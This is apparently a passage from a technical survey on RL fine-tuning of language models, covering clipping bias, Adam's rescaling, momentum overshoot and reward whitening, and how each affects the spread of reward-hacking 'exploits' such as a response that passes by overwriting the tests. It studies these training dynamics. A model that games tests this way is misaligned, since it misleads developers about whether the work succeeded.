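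Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the effect for a whole vocabulary. They split the change in entropy from one small update into a contribution from the reward and one from each clipping limit. With random rewards, the reward's contribution is zero. Under the natural gradient, this leaves

change in entropy ≈ ηm[p(S_low − H) − q(S_high − H)]

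Here η is the learning rate, m is the average of the advantage with negative values counted as zero, and H is the entropy before the update. The next token has probability p of being one that has fallen below its lower limit and probability q of being one that has risen above its upper limit. S_low and S_high are the average surprisals of those tokens, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability. Entropy is the average surprisal of all tokens, so S_low − H and S_high − H are positive when the tokens outside their limits are unusually rare. In that case, the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it. In the two-behavior example, the formula gives −0.21ηm at a share of 13% and +0.17ηm at 7%.

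Park and colleagues prove these signs for a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one token, after a single update from one sample of that token. Language models often concentrate their probability this way. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.

### Entropy in models trained on noise

To test the theory, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K questions with coin-flip rewards. They used 16 updates per batch, groups of 8 and no division by the standard deviation. With both limits at 0.2, entropy fell, so the upper limit had the larger effect. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy, and loosening the lower limit reduced it. Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models, and when the random rewards came from biased coins or a normal distribution.

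By contrast, the entropy of a Qwen model with random initial weights varied by only about 0.00005 over 30 passes through the data, even with clipping limits of 0.02. This model gives every token almost the same probability, so the result fits the theory, in which the bias depends on some tokens being much rarer than others.

The proof leaves out Adam and shared parameters, so Park and colleagues also tested clipping in a more realistic update. They gave a Qwen2.5-3B model one ordinary update with real rewards, then copied the model and optimizer state and ran the next update four times: with no clipping, with only the upper limit, with only the lower limit, and with both. Averaged over 18 comparisons, the upper limit alone lowered entropy by 0.0016, the lower limit alone raised it by 0.0005, and the two together lowered it by 0.0009. Because the four updates differed only in clipping, this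 is strong evidence for the direction of the effect.

Entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution, so we can't use it to tell what happens to a particular rare behavior. A separate experiment with real math rewards gives slightly more direct evidence. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy hardly changed (38.0% to 38.2%), but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%. This suggests that the upper limit had been suppressing some rare successes. Each setting had only three runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points.

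### Code reasoning in Qwen models

In the best-known experiment with random rewards, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The model was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% of the time without it. Under random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to as much as 95.6%, an increase of about 2.5 in log-odds. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 percentage points, roughly half of the measured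 gain. Other habits must therefore have changed too, and Shao and colleagues suggest that the model also repeated itself less.

Shao and colleagues trace the change to clipping, because rare tokens easily reach the upper limit and very common ones never do. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but state the clipping explanation more firmly in a February 2026 revision.

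They tested the explanation by preventing clipping in three ways: switching it off in the loss, enlarging the mini-batches, and sampling fewer rollouts. The last two changes leave one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. None of the three runs reproduced the rise in code reasoning within 650 steps. In a separate comparison, the average probability of sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

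Repeating the runs with other random seeds weakened this evidence. With clipping turned off in the loss, results varied widely and some runs reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch were stable, but they made only an eighth as many gradient updates, so a slow change might not have had time to appear.

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards usually did not help Llama and OLMo models. This is consistent with the clipping explanation, because strengthening a common habit improves accuracy only if the habit is useful. One OLMo model already wrote code in 98% of its responses, but those responses were right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for responses without code.

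### The dispute over clipping and contamination

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment with similar settings and concluded instead that clipping is too weak to explain the gains. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that, at these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit.

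The calculation doesn't settle the question, because it compares the sizes of the two effects but not their directions. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, so its effects partly cancel over many updates, while a consistent bias accumulates. If the random pushes were 17 times as large as the bias and independent from one update to the next, the accumulated bias would match their typical total after about 300 updates. Shao and colleagues' runs had about 2,400 updates over 300 steps. The gains in runs without clipping are a more serious objection to the clipping explanation, which doesn't predict them.

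Another of Shao and colleagues' own results is hard to explain by clipping. Lowering the probability of a reward to 0.1% slowed the improvement but did not prevent it. With 64 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt, only about one group per batch would contain both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. Nearly all tokens would have an advantage of zero, so clipping could affect very few of them.

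Chen and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. Accuracy also improved with clipping. They propose that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because, when most answers in a group are correct, few incorrect ones can receive a reward by mistake, and the correct answers lose less of the total advantage that accurate rewards would have given them. However, in their analysis, random rewards still give correct answers an average advantage of zero, no matter how strong the language model is. The analysis can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it rises.

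Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the Qwen gains mainly to data contamination, meaning the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced any of the endings exactly. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain.

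Contamination and clipping can both be part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues use the clipping bias to explain how random rewards strengthen memorized answers that already have a high probability. They disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about which common behavior grows. Some of the measured gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy, so part of the improvement was adaptation to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that studies of this kind underestimated the starting scores.

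Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could considerably raise or lower a model's reasoning accuracy under PPO and GRPO, but left it roughly unchanged under RLOO. In a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO favored options that were more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not. This preference matches the direction of the clipping bias, although GRPO also differs from the plain policy gradient in its normalization.

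*Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of unreliable rewards, treats the cause of the accuracy gains as an open question. Clipping's effect on entropy is much less controversial. Chen and colleagues also found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and they dispute only the claim that lower entropy caused the higher accuracy.

### Clipping bias and sampling drift

Random rewards can change a policy even without clipping, because a finite batch rarely gives each behavior equal rewards and penalties. In the two-behavior model with advantages of ±1 and a learning rate of 1, each group of G rollouts moves the log-odds of a behavior by a random amount with mean zero and variance x(1 − x)/G, where x is the behavior's share. This sampling drift is analogous to genetic drift. With groups of 8, the log-odds typically drift by one unit in about 32 updates when the share starts at 50%,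 but in about 800 when it starts at 1%.

Drift has no preferred direction in log-odds, so it averages out over many runs, whereas clipping bias has the same direction in every run with the same starting share. Both weaken in larger batches, which have less sampling noise, because the bias acts only on movements that this noise produces. If the batch matched the true averages exactly, random rewards would not move the policy and clipping would have no effect.

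In a small number of runs, however, drift can look like a directed effect. Code reasoning started at 65%, which is closer to 95.6% than to 4.4% in log-odds. If its log-odds followed an unbiased random walk with small steps, it would reach 95.6% before 4.4% in about 60% of runs. So if training lasted long enough for drift to go that far, several unclipped runs with more code and higher accuracy would not be surprising.

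Drift can also change average entropy. Suppose a behavior has a 10% share, and its log-odds are equally likely to rise or fall by 0.5. Its share becomes 15.5% or 6.3%, an average of 10.9%, so the average share rises even though the average log-odds stay the same. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with two behaviors and small unclipped updates, average entropy rises if the rarer behavior's share is below 17.6% and falls otherwise. Entropy could therefore rise in their unclipped runs without a consistent push toward rare behaviors.

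Separating the two effects for a particular behavior would require comparing its average log-odds between many runs with clipping and many without, all with the same number of updates. Shao and colleagues' ablation comes closest, but the number of updates differed and the unclipped runs varied too much for a precise estimate.

### The effect on common and rare exploits

The direction of the clipping bias depends on how common the exploit already is. If the exploit appears in 1% of responses, symmetric clipping limits tend to suppress it even when it earns nothing extra, which adds to the slow start expected from the plain gradient. If it appears in 90%, the same limits tend to reinforce it. If developers then partly repaired the verifier so that the exploit and the honest solution each passed half the time, the plain gradient would have no systematic effect on the exploit's log-odds, but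 clipping would still tend to raise them.

The bias is probably small compared with an ordinary reward gap. In the two-behavior example, clipping pushes a rare behavior down as hard as a reward gap of −0.5 would, but only while its token is above the upper limit. If the token spent 10% of updates above the upper limit and 5% below the lower one, the average push would match a reward gap of about −0.025. An exploit that passes where honest attempts fail has a gap of 1, which would easily outweigh that push. The bias matters most when an exploit earns about the same as the behavior it competes with.

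DAPO's higher upper limit should weaken the bias and might reverse it. With an upper limit of 0.28 and a lower limit of 0.2, the log-odds of a token with 10% probability must rise by 0.28 to reach the upper limit but fall by only 0.25 to reach the lower one. The lower limit can also have a large effect. When Park and colleagues tightened it to 0.1 in experiments with real rewards, entropy grew out of control at all three upper limits they tried.

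None of these experiments measured the bias on an actual exploit. The closest case is code reasoning, whose share Shao and colleagues tracked under random rewards, but code reasoning is a legitimate way to solve problems and was already common. The prediction that clipping holds back a rare exploit regardless of its reward is based on the two-behavior calculation and Park and colleagues' entropy measurements.

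## Adam against plain gradient descent: step sizes that ignore the size of the reward

Clipping determines which gradients reach the optimizer, which then sets how far each parameter moves. The usual optimizer for language models is AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so a weakly rewarded exploit can move a parameter as fast as a strongly rewarded one if little else is moving that parameter.

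### Momentum and a running gradient size

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every parameter. If g is the parameter's gradient at the current step, the averages change to

m = β1 × (previous m) + (1 − β1)g

v = β2 × (previous v) + (1 − β2)g²

and the parameter moves by

αm/(√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The recommended settings are 0.9 for β1, 0.999 for β2 and 10⁻⁸ for ε. Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up early in training to correct their bias toward zero.

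The momentum m averages roughly the last ten gradients, and √v measures the gradient's typical size over roughly the last thousand steps. If a parameter's gradient is always 0.001, both m and √v settle at 0.001 and the parameter moves by α per step, the same distance as if the gradient were always 5. A gradient that keeps changing sign has a small m and a large √v, so the parameter hardly moves.

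In *Dissecting Adam*, Balles and Hennig (2017) write the same update as a direction and a length. The direction is the sign of m, and the length is α/√(1 + η²), where η² is the gradient's variance divided by the square of its mean. A consistent gradient therefore produces a full step even when it is small, while noise shortens the step. Momentum has less effect on the length. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* that adding momentum to plain gradient descent only rescales the learning rate when the gradient changes little over the momentum's short memory.

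### Multiplying every reward by a constant

Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that Adam cancels out the scale of the reward. Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by 100. Every advantage and every gradient also grows 100-fold. The momentum m then grows 100-fold and v grows 10,000-fold, so m/√v stays the same and training follows the same path as before.

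GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which already cancels any factor common to all the rewards. The result therefore matters most for methods that skip this division, such as Dr. GRPO, because with Adam, scaling down all the rewards doesn't slow an exploit in those methods either.

The proof assumes training has no KL penalty. The penalty's gradient does not grow with the rewards, so in a method without the division, multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient by ten. Many training programs also cap the overall size of the gradient before applying Adam. This can make the result fail too, because larger rewards cause the gradient to exceed the cap in more batches.

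The stability constant ε must also be much smaller than √v. Fontana and colleagues note that some reinforcement learning code sets ε to 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the usual value. When ε is much larger than √v, the update is close to αm/ε, which is plain gradient descent with momentum, so the step size again depends on the size of the reward.

This can happen even at the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. According to *MiniMax-M1*, most of that model's gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. At the usual ε, a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ moves its parameter by only a millionth of the learning rate. The MiniMax team found that the default settings of a common training library could keep training from converging, and lowered ε to 10⁻¹⁵ and β2 to 0.95. At that ε, the same gradient produces a step of about 0.91 times the learning rate. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also describes runs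 with an ε of 10⁻¹⁵. Whether training ignores the size of the reward can therefore depend on ε, which papers often don't report, as Fontana and colleagues point out.

### Momentum past the clipping limit

After clipping has set a token's gradient to zero, Adam's momentum still contains the earlier gradients, so the parameters keep moving. Fontana and colleagues calculate that each step with a gradient of zero multiplies m by β1 and √v by √β2, so the update is multiplied by β1/√β2. With β1 at 0.9 and β2 at 0.95, the first update after clipping is still 92% as large as the last one before it, and the fifth is about two thirds as large. Plain gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9 behaves similarly, with 90% remaining at the first update and 59% at the fifth.

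Suppose each update on a batch raises a rare token's log-odds by 0.02. The tenth update takes the token's probability to 1.22 times its value at sampling, just past the usual limit of 1.2, and clipping removes the gradient. Without momentum, the probability would stay there. With momentum and 16 updates per batch, the six remaining updates carry it to about 1.34 times its value at sampling. The next batch's limit is then relative to this higher probability.

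The overshoot disappears if the trainer makes only one update per batch, because clipping then has no effect. It shrinks if a KL penalty or other rollouts push the parameters back. The proof also assumes that the gradients before clipping pointed steadily toward the limit, since otherwise they would have built up little momentum in that direction.

Fontana and colleagues suggest that clipping may be unnecessary, because GRPO also converges with one update per batch. That is weak evidence about trainers that reuse a batch many times, which gives the policy more opportunity to drift.

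### The growth of an exploit under Adam

None of this describes how an exploit's share changes over time. The growth law below was calculated for the two-behavior model using Balles and Hennig's formula and is not a published result.

Suppose that all N rollouts in a step share a single log-odds parameter z, that only the exploit's reward moves it, and that the exploit is rare. The number of exploits in a batch then has a mean of Nx and a variance of about Nx. Each one adds about Δ/N to the gradient, where Δ is the reward gap. The gradient therefore has a mean of Δx and a variance of Δ²x/N. Dividing the variance by the squared mean gives an η² of 1/(Nx), so the log-odds rise at an average rate of

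dz/dt = √(Nx/(1 + Nx))

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The reward gap has canceled out. An exploit that earns 0.01 more than the alternative spreads as fast as one that earns 1 more.

Once exploits appear in most batches, Nx is well above 1 and the log-odds rise by nearly one learning rate per step, so growth is logistic. While most batches contain no exploits, Nx is well below 1 and the log-odds rise by about √(Nx) learning rates per step. The share's growth rate is then proportional to the share's three-halves power, as it is under GRPO's division with very large groups.

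The runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used 768 rollouts per gradient step. With batches of that size, growth changes from one kind to the other at a share of about 0.13%. The next table gives the formula's takeover times for batches of 768 and 64 rollouts.

| Starting share | Takeover time, 64 rollouts | Takeover time, 768 rollouts | Takeover time, replicator equation with Δ = 1 |
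|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 11.2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 28.5 | 13.0 | 9.2 |

With Adam and 768 rollouts, an exploit that starts at 0.1% takes 1.6 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. With plain gradient descent it takes 9.4 times as long, so in this idealized case Adam removes almost all of the extra delay for rare exploits. Adam also cancels most of the speedup from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. While an exploit is rare, that division multiplies all of its nonzero gradients by about the same number, which doesn't change the size of Adam's steps.

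The natural gradient also produces logistic growth, but at a speed proportional to the reward gap. In a large batch, Adam divides by the size of the gradient, so neither the reward gap nor the exploit's rarity affects the step size. Kingma and Ba compare Adam to a more cautious natural gradient that divides by the square root of an estimate of the Fisher information. That comparison fits the phase when the exploit is rare, where dividing by the square root removes only half of the penalty on rarity.

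The formula assumes, as Balles and Hennig do, that the distribution of gradients stays roughly constant over the steps that the two averages cover. A spreading exploit violates this assumption because its gradient keeps growing. Since √v still reflects the smaller gradients of several hundred steps earlier, Adam divides by too small a number. If the gradient grows by 1% per step and β2 is 0.999, each step settles at about 4.2 times the learning rate. The exploit would then grow by 1% per step, where the formula gives 0.24%. With β2 at 0.95, √v follows the gradient more closely, and the step is only about 1.1 times the learning rate.

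This delay makes the first half of a takeover faster than in the table. The second half is slower, because the gradient begins to shrink after the share passes one half, while √v is still large from the peak.

### Parameters that the ordinary task also moves

In a language model, the parameters that favor an exploit are also used to solve the task. Their v comes mostly from the squared gradients of ordinary successes and failures, and a rare exploit hardly changes it. Adam therefore divides by a nearly constant √v, which only rescales the learning rate, so the exploit spreads by the same law as under plain gradient descent.

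Suppose the ordinary task's gradient on the exploit's log-odds parameter averages zero and has typical size s. Its variance, s², adds to that of the exploit's own gradient. For comparison, the exploit's average gradient is x(1 − x) when Δ is 1, so it never exceeds 0.25. The takeover times below are for 768 rollouts per step.

| Size of the ordinary gradient, s | Takeover time from 1% | Takeover time from 0.1% | Ratio |
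|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 14.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 103 | 8.2 |

With s at 0.1, the penalty on rare exploits is almost back to 9.4, its value under the plain gradient. The reward gap also matters again, because halving it has the same effect as doubling s, which nearly doubles the longest time in the table. This doesn't conflict with Fontana and colleagues' result, because multiplying all the rewards would also enlarge the ordinary gradient. Scaling down all rewards therefore can't slow the exploit under Adam, though a reward penalty on the exploit alone can.

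The ordinary gradient may shrink during a run. As the model learns to solve most of its training prompts, more groups have identical rewards and contribute no gradient. The running size √v then falls, and the same exploit gradient produces a larger step. If the ordinary gradient stopped completely, √v would take about 1,400 steps to halve with β2 at 0.999, but only about 27 with β2 at 0.95. An exploit with a small reward gap could therefore spread faster late in training even if the gap stayed the same.

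### The first exploit after a quiet period

Adam reacts most strongly to a gradient that follows a long silence. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been zero for thousands of steps and the first exploit then produces a gradient g. The momentum becomes (1 − β1)g and √v becomes √(1 − β2)|g|, so the parameter moves by

(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2)

times the learning rate. At the usual settings this is 0.1/0.0316, or about 3.2. At MiniMax's settings it is only 0.45. The size of g cancels, so the exploit's reward has no influence on the jump.

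The jump reaches 3.2 times the learning rate only if the first exploit arrives late in a long run. Adam's bias correction keeps earlier jumps smaller, so an exploit that first appears at step 270 causes a jump of about 1.5 times the learning rate.

Kingma and Ba present 3.2 times the learning rate as the largest possible step at these settings, but several exploits in a row can produce a larger one. If ten consecutive batches produce the same gradient after a long run of zero gradients, m reaches 65% of that gradient while √v reaches only 10% of it, so the tenth step is about 6.5 times the learning rate. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a higher general bound of √((1 − β1)/(1 − β2)) times the learning rate, which is 10 times the learning rate at the usual settings.

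After a single exploit, Adam's momentum keeps moving the weights in the same direction even if no further exploits appear. The steps add up to about 32 times the learning rate, or about 6 times at MiniMax's settings. With plain gradient descent, the exploit causes only one step, proportional to its advantage.

Each isolated exploit moves the log-odds by the same total, so the share of extremely rare exploits again grows at a rate proportional to its square. At the usual settings, this happens when exploits are more than about a thousand steps apart. With batches of 768, that is fewer than about one in 770,000 rollouts.

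Sharing parameters with the ordinary task weakens the jump even more than it weakens steady growth. One exploit among 768 rollouts has a gradient of about 0.0013. If the ordinary task's gradient is typically about 0.01, the exploit's steps add up to 0.13 times the learning rate instead of 32 times. The large jump therefore requires either parameters that almost nothing else uses or a stretch of training in which nearly every group has identical rewards. It also requires ε to be negligible compared with √v, which may itself be tiny after a long period with almost no gradient.

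### Training language models without Adam

Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent is one way to test whether reinforcement learning needs Adam's rescaling. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do We Need Adam?* with Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model with GRPO on math problems, using AdamW, plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and RMSProp, which keeps the division by √v but drops the momentum. The table gives average scores over six math and science tests at two limits on response length.

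| Model and response limit in tokens | AdamW | Plain gradient descent | Momentum only | Division only (RMSProp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

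On six tests, plain gradient descent matched AdamW to within 3 points. Differences of that size mean little, since two of the tests have only 30 problems each. On four coding tests, Qwen3-1.7B solved 8.7 percentage points more problems on the first try after plain gradient descent than after AdamW. The two optimizers were close under PPO and in a 500-step run on synthetic tasks, where plain gradient descent finished 0.6 to 1.5 points behind.

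Plain gradient descent needed a learning rate of 0.1 in most of these runs, compared with 0.000001 for AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues tried five learning rates for plain gradient descent on one model but report only one for AdamW, so the comparison may slightly favor plain gradient descent. It is still good evidence that these models can learn math and code without Adam.

Mukherjee and colleagues offer two measurements as an explanation, both from Qwen3-1.7B at step 50. One is the standard deviation of √v across 430 million parameters, which was 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning and 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ in supervised fine-tuning, about 22 times as large. If √v were the same for every parameter, Adam would give them all the same effective learning rate and would not change the direction of the update.

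However, a small standard deviation does not establish this, because gradients that are all smaller also have a smaller standard deviation. The relative differences between parameters matter more, and they remained large. Adam's effective learning rates ranged from about 0.1 to 100, with most between 1 and 10. The upper end is the maximum that an ε of 10⁻⁸ allows. Adam can therefore still amplify an exploit's gradient several times more on one parameter than on another.

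The other measurement compares the momentum with the next gradient, using the cosine between them. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, so in reinforcement learning the momentum was almost no help in predicting the next gradient's direction. This makes a large overshoot past the clipping limit less likely across the model as a whole, although repeated updates on one batch probably point in more similar directions than updates on different batches.

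Gradients can have a near-zero cosine with each other and still push steadily toward one behavior. If 5% of each gradient's length pointed consistently toward an exploit and the rest were random, the cosine between two gradients would average only about 0.0025. Over many steps, the random parts would partly cancel, while the small consistent part would accumulate.

In Qwen3-8B, AdamW measurably changed about 9% of parameters, while plain gradient descent changed 0.01%. Adding only momentum to gradient descent left the figure at 0.01%, while RMSProp raised it to 14%, so the division must be responsible. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the division enlarges tiny updates that would otherwise be lost when the weights are rounded. An exploit's small gradient could survive rounding in the same way, but they did not test this.

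These results suggest that Adam's distortion of the update across parameters has little effect on final accuracy. They are much weaker evidence about exploits, which Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure, because two runs can reach the same score even if a rare behavior spreads at different speeds in each. The comparison also does not show how much Adam's changing step size matters over time. Even if √v were identical for every parameter, Adam would take larger steps relative to the gradient as all the gradients shrank, whereas plain gradient descent would not.

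Other work suggests that the choice of optimizer does affect training. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares AdamW with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across the directions of each weight matrix. Under GRPO, Muon raised agents' success late in training by 9.5 percentage points at one learning rate and by 11 points at a higher rate, though the confidence interval for the 11-point gain included zero. Muon also moved the policy farther from the reference model, which might allow more exploits as well as more useful behavior.

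*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training with a version of Muon that carries no momentum from one batch to the next. The developers chose it for stability and to save memory, and did not compare it with other optimizers. Without momentum, an exploit that appears in only one batch stops moving the weights after that batch. But Muon still normalizes the size of each update, so a batch whose only signal is a small reward difference can move the weights as far as a batch full of large ones.

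## Whitening rewards across a batch or for each part of the reward

Many trainers rescale rewards or advantages over the whole batch before computing the gradient. This whitening multiplies every prompt's advantages by the same factor, so Adam cancels much of its effect. The remaining effect depends on how suddenly the batch's reward spread changes and on where the trainer applies the KL penalty. Whitening has a much larger effect when the reward has several parts and the trainer rescales each one separately.

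### Several operations with one name

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines whitening as rescaling to zero mean and unit variance, but actual programs differ in what they rescale and when. OpenAI's 2019 code for training language models on human preferences does it twice. As Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) explains, the code first adds a KL penalty to each token's reward. In each minibatch, it then divides the rewards' deviations from their mean μ by their standard deviation σ and adds the mean back:

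r′ = (r − μ)/σ + μ

PPO estimates advantages from these rewards, and the code whitens the advantages too, this time setting their mean to 0. The code also rescales the reward model's scores once, before policy training, so that the scores of the initial model's responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Later programs keep different parts of this procedure. TRL's version of PPO whitens advantages, according to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025). *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes another training library, lists both reward normalization and advantage normalization with statistics from all machines. Reward scaling, a related operation, divides each reward by a running estimate of the spread of past returns. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO's training curves looked much the same with and without reward scaling.

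*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward and uses batch statistics instead. The basic version, which needs only one response per prompt, subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. Another version, for several responses per prompt, first subtracts the mean for each prompt's responses.

| Operation | Formula | Example |
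|---|---|---|
| Reward whitening | (r − μ)/σ + μ over a minibatch | OpenAI's 2019 code |
| Advantage whitening | (A − mean)/σ over a minibatch or batch | OpenAI's 2019 code, TRL's PPO, basic REINFORCE++ |
| Group mean with batch division | (r − group mean)/σ over the batch | REINFORCE++ with baseline |
| Reward scaling | r/(running spread of returns) | Tested in *Secrets of RLHF* |

With the mean added back, r′ equals r/σ + μ(1 − 1/σ), so every token receives the same extra reward, μ(1 − 1/σ), which is negative if μ is positive and σ is below 1. Suppose every response has 30 tokens and earns 4.5 on the last one and nothing on the others. Then μ is 0.15, σ is about 0.81, and the extra reward is about −0.036 per token. A response ten tokens shorter gains about 0.36, or 6% of the rescaled final reward of 5.6.

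This may help explain an ablation result from Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Summarization models trained with reward whitening wrote shorter summaries, which a language-model judge preferred less often. At equal lengths, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well. Huang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

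### An exploit on a hard prompt

An example batch has two prompts with eight responses each. On the easy prompt, six responses pass legitimately. On the hard prompt, one response passes by overwriting the tests and the other seven fail. The table gives each response's advantage under three rules.

| Response | Group mean, group division | Group mean, batch division | Batch mean, batch division |
|---|---|---|---|
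| Success on the easy prompt | 0.58 | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| Failure on the easy prompt | −1.73 | −1.95 | −0.88 |
| Exploit on the hard prompt | 2.65 | 2.27 | 1.13 |
| Failure on the hard prompt | −0.38 | −0.32 | −0.88 |

When advantages are divided by each group's standard deviation, the exploit's advantage is 4.6 times that of an honest success on the easy prompt. With the same group means but the batch's standard deviation, the ratio is 3.5, the same as with no division. Group division therefore raises the exploit's relative weight 1.3-fold in these groups of eight. In groups of 64, it raises that weight 3.5-fold if one response is an exploit on the hard prompt and 48 succeed on the easy one.

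Subtracting the batch mean gives the exploit the same advantage as an easy success, but this doesn't slow the exploit's spread on average. When all eight responses to the hard prompt fail, their advantages are negative instead of zero. The update moves probability away from them and some of it to the exploit. These small gains make up for the smaller increase when a response does use the exploit.

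If other prompts keep the batch's standard deviation steady, dividing by it only scales the learning rate by a constant, so the exploit follows the plain-gradient law. The next table gives takeover times in the two-behavior model, assuming a batch standard deviation of 0.4 and rewards with their group mean subtracted.

| Update rule | From 1% | From 0.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group division, groups of 8 | 44 | 387 | 8.9 |
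| Batch division, groups of 8 | 49 | 463 | 9.4 |
| Group division, groups of 64 | 23 | 142 | 6.3 |
| Batch division, groups of 64 | 44 | 412 | 9.4 |

Replacing group division with batch division barely delays the exploit in groups of eight, but in groups of 64 the exploit takes almost three times as long to spread from 0.1%.

Batch division loses this benefit if the exploit is the only thing in the batch that earns a reward. The batch then behaves like one large group, and growth follows the three-halves law. With the batch mean subtracted, a single exploit among 1,024 responses has an advantage of about 32, whereas group division in groups of eight would limit it to 2.65. Batch whitening avoided the collapse in the prediction-bonus experiments because finished chores kept the divisor large, but it would not have this protection on a training set that the model almost always fails.

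### What Adam cancels

Adam cancels any slowly changing factor that scales the whole batch, so if a trainer subtracts group means, dividing by the batch standard deviation should give nearly the same result as not dividing at all.

Adam cannot cancel scaling factors that differ between prompts when those prompts share parameters, because it receives only the sum of their gradients. It therefore does not undo the extra weight that group division gives the hard prompt. Ge and colleagues describe group division as an adaptive step size for each prompt, whereas Adam adapts the step for each parameter. The two would be equivalent only if every prompt had its own parameters.

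Sudden changes in the reward spread, by contrast, can change the size of an exploit's steps. Suppose training moves on to prompts that the model mostly solves, and the batch's standard deviation drops from 0.4 to 0.1. The ordinary task's gradients would shrink about fourfold, but whitening restores them to their old size, so Adam's divisor √v stays the same. Whitening also makes the gradient from an exploit whose rewards have not changed four times as large, so the exploit's steps grow by the same factor.

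Whitening enlarges the exploit's steps immediately. Without it, Adam would eventually enlarge them in the same way, but only as √v shrank, which takes more than a thousand steps at the usual β2 of 0.999.

The KL penalty is the other exception. OpenAI's 2019 code and basic REINFORCE++ whiten the reward and penalty together, which leaves their relative strength unchanged. REINFORCE++ with baseline keeps the penalty in a separate term. Dividing only the reward term by σ is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by σ, so a drop in σ from 0.4 to 0.1 makes the penalty four times weaker relative to the reward. Adam can't correct this because the division rescales only one of the two terms. An exploit that the penalty had held back could then spread.

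### Batch and group normalization in training runs

Group division amplifies meaningless small differences when a group's rewards are similar. Hu and colleagues argue that the division is unstable in this case because the divisor approaches zero and makes the advantage explode, but the advantage cannot exceed √(G − 1), so the amplification is the more serious problem.

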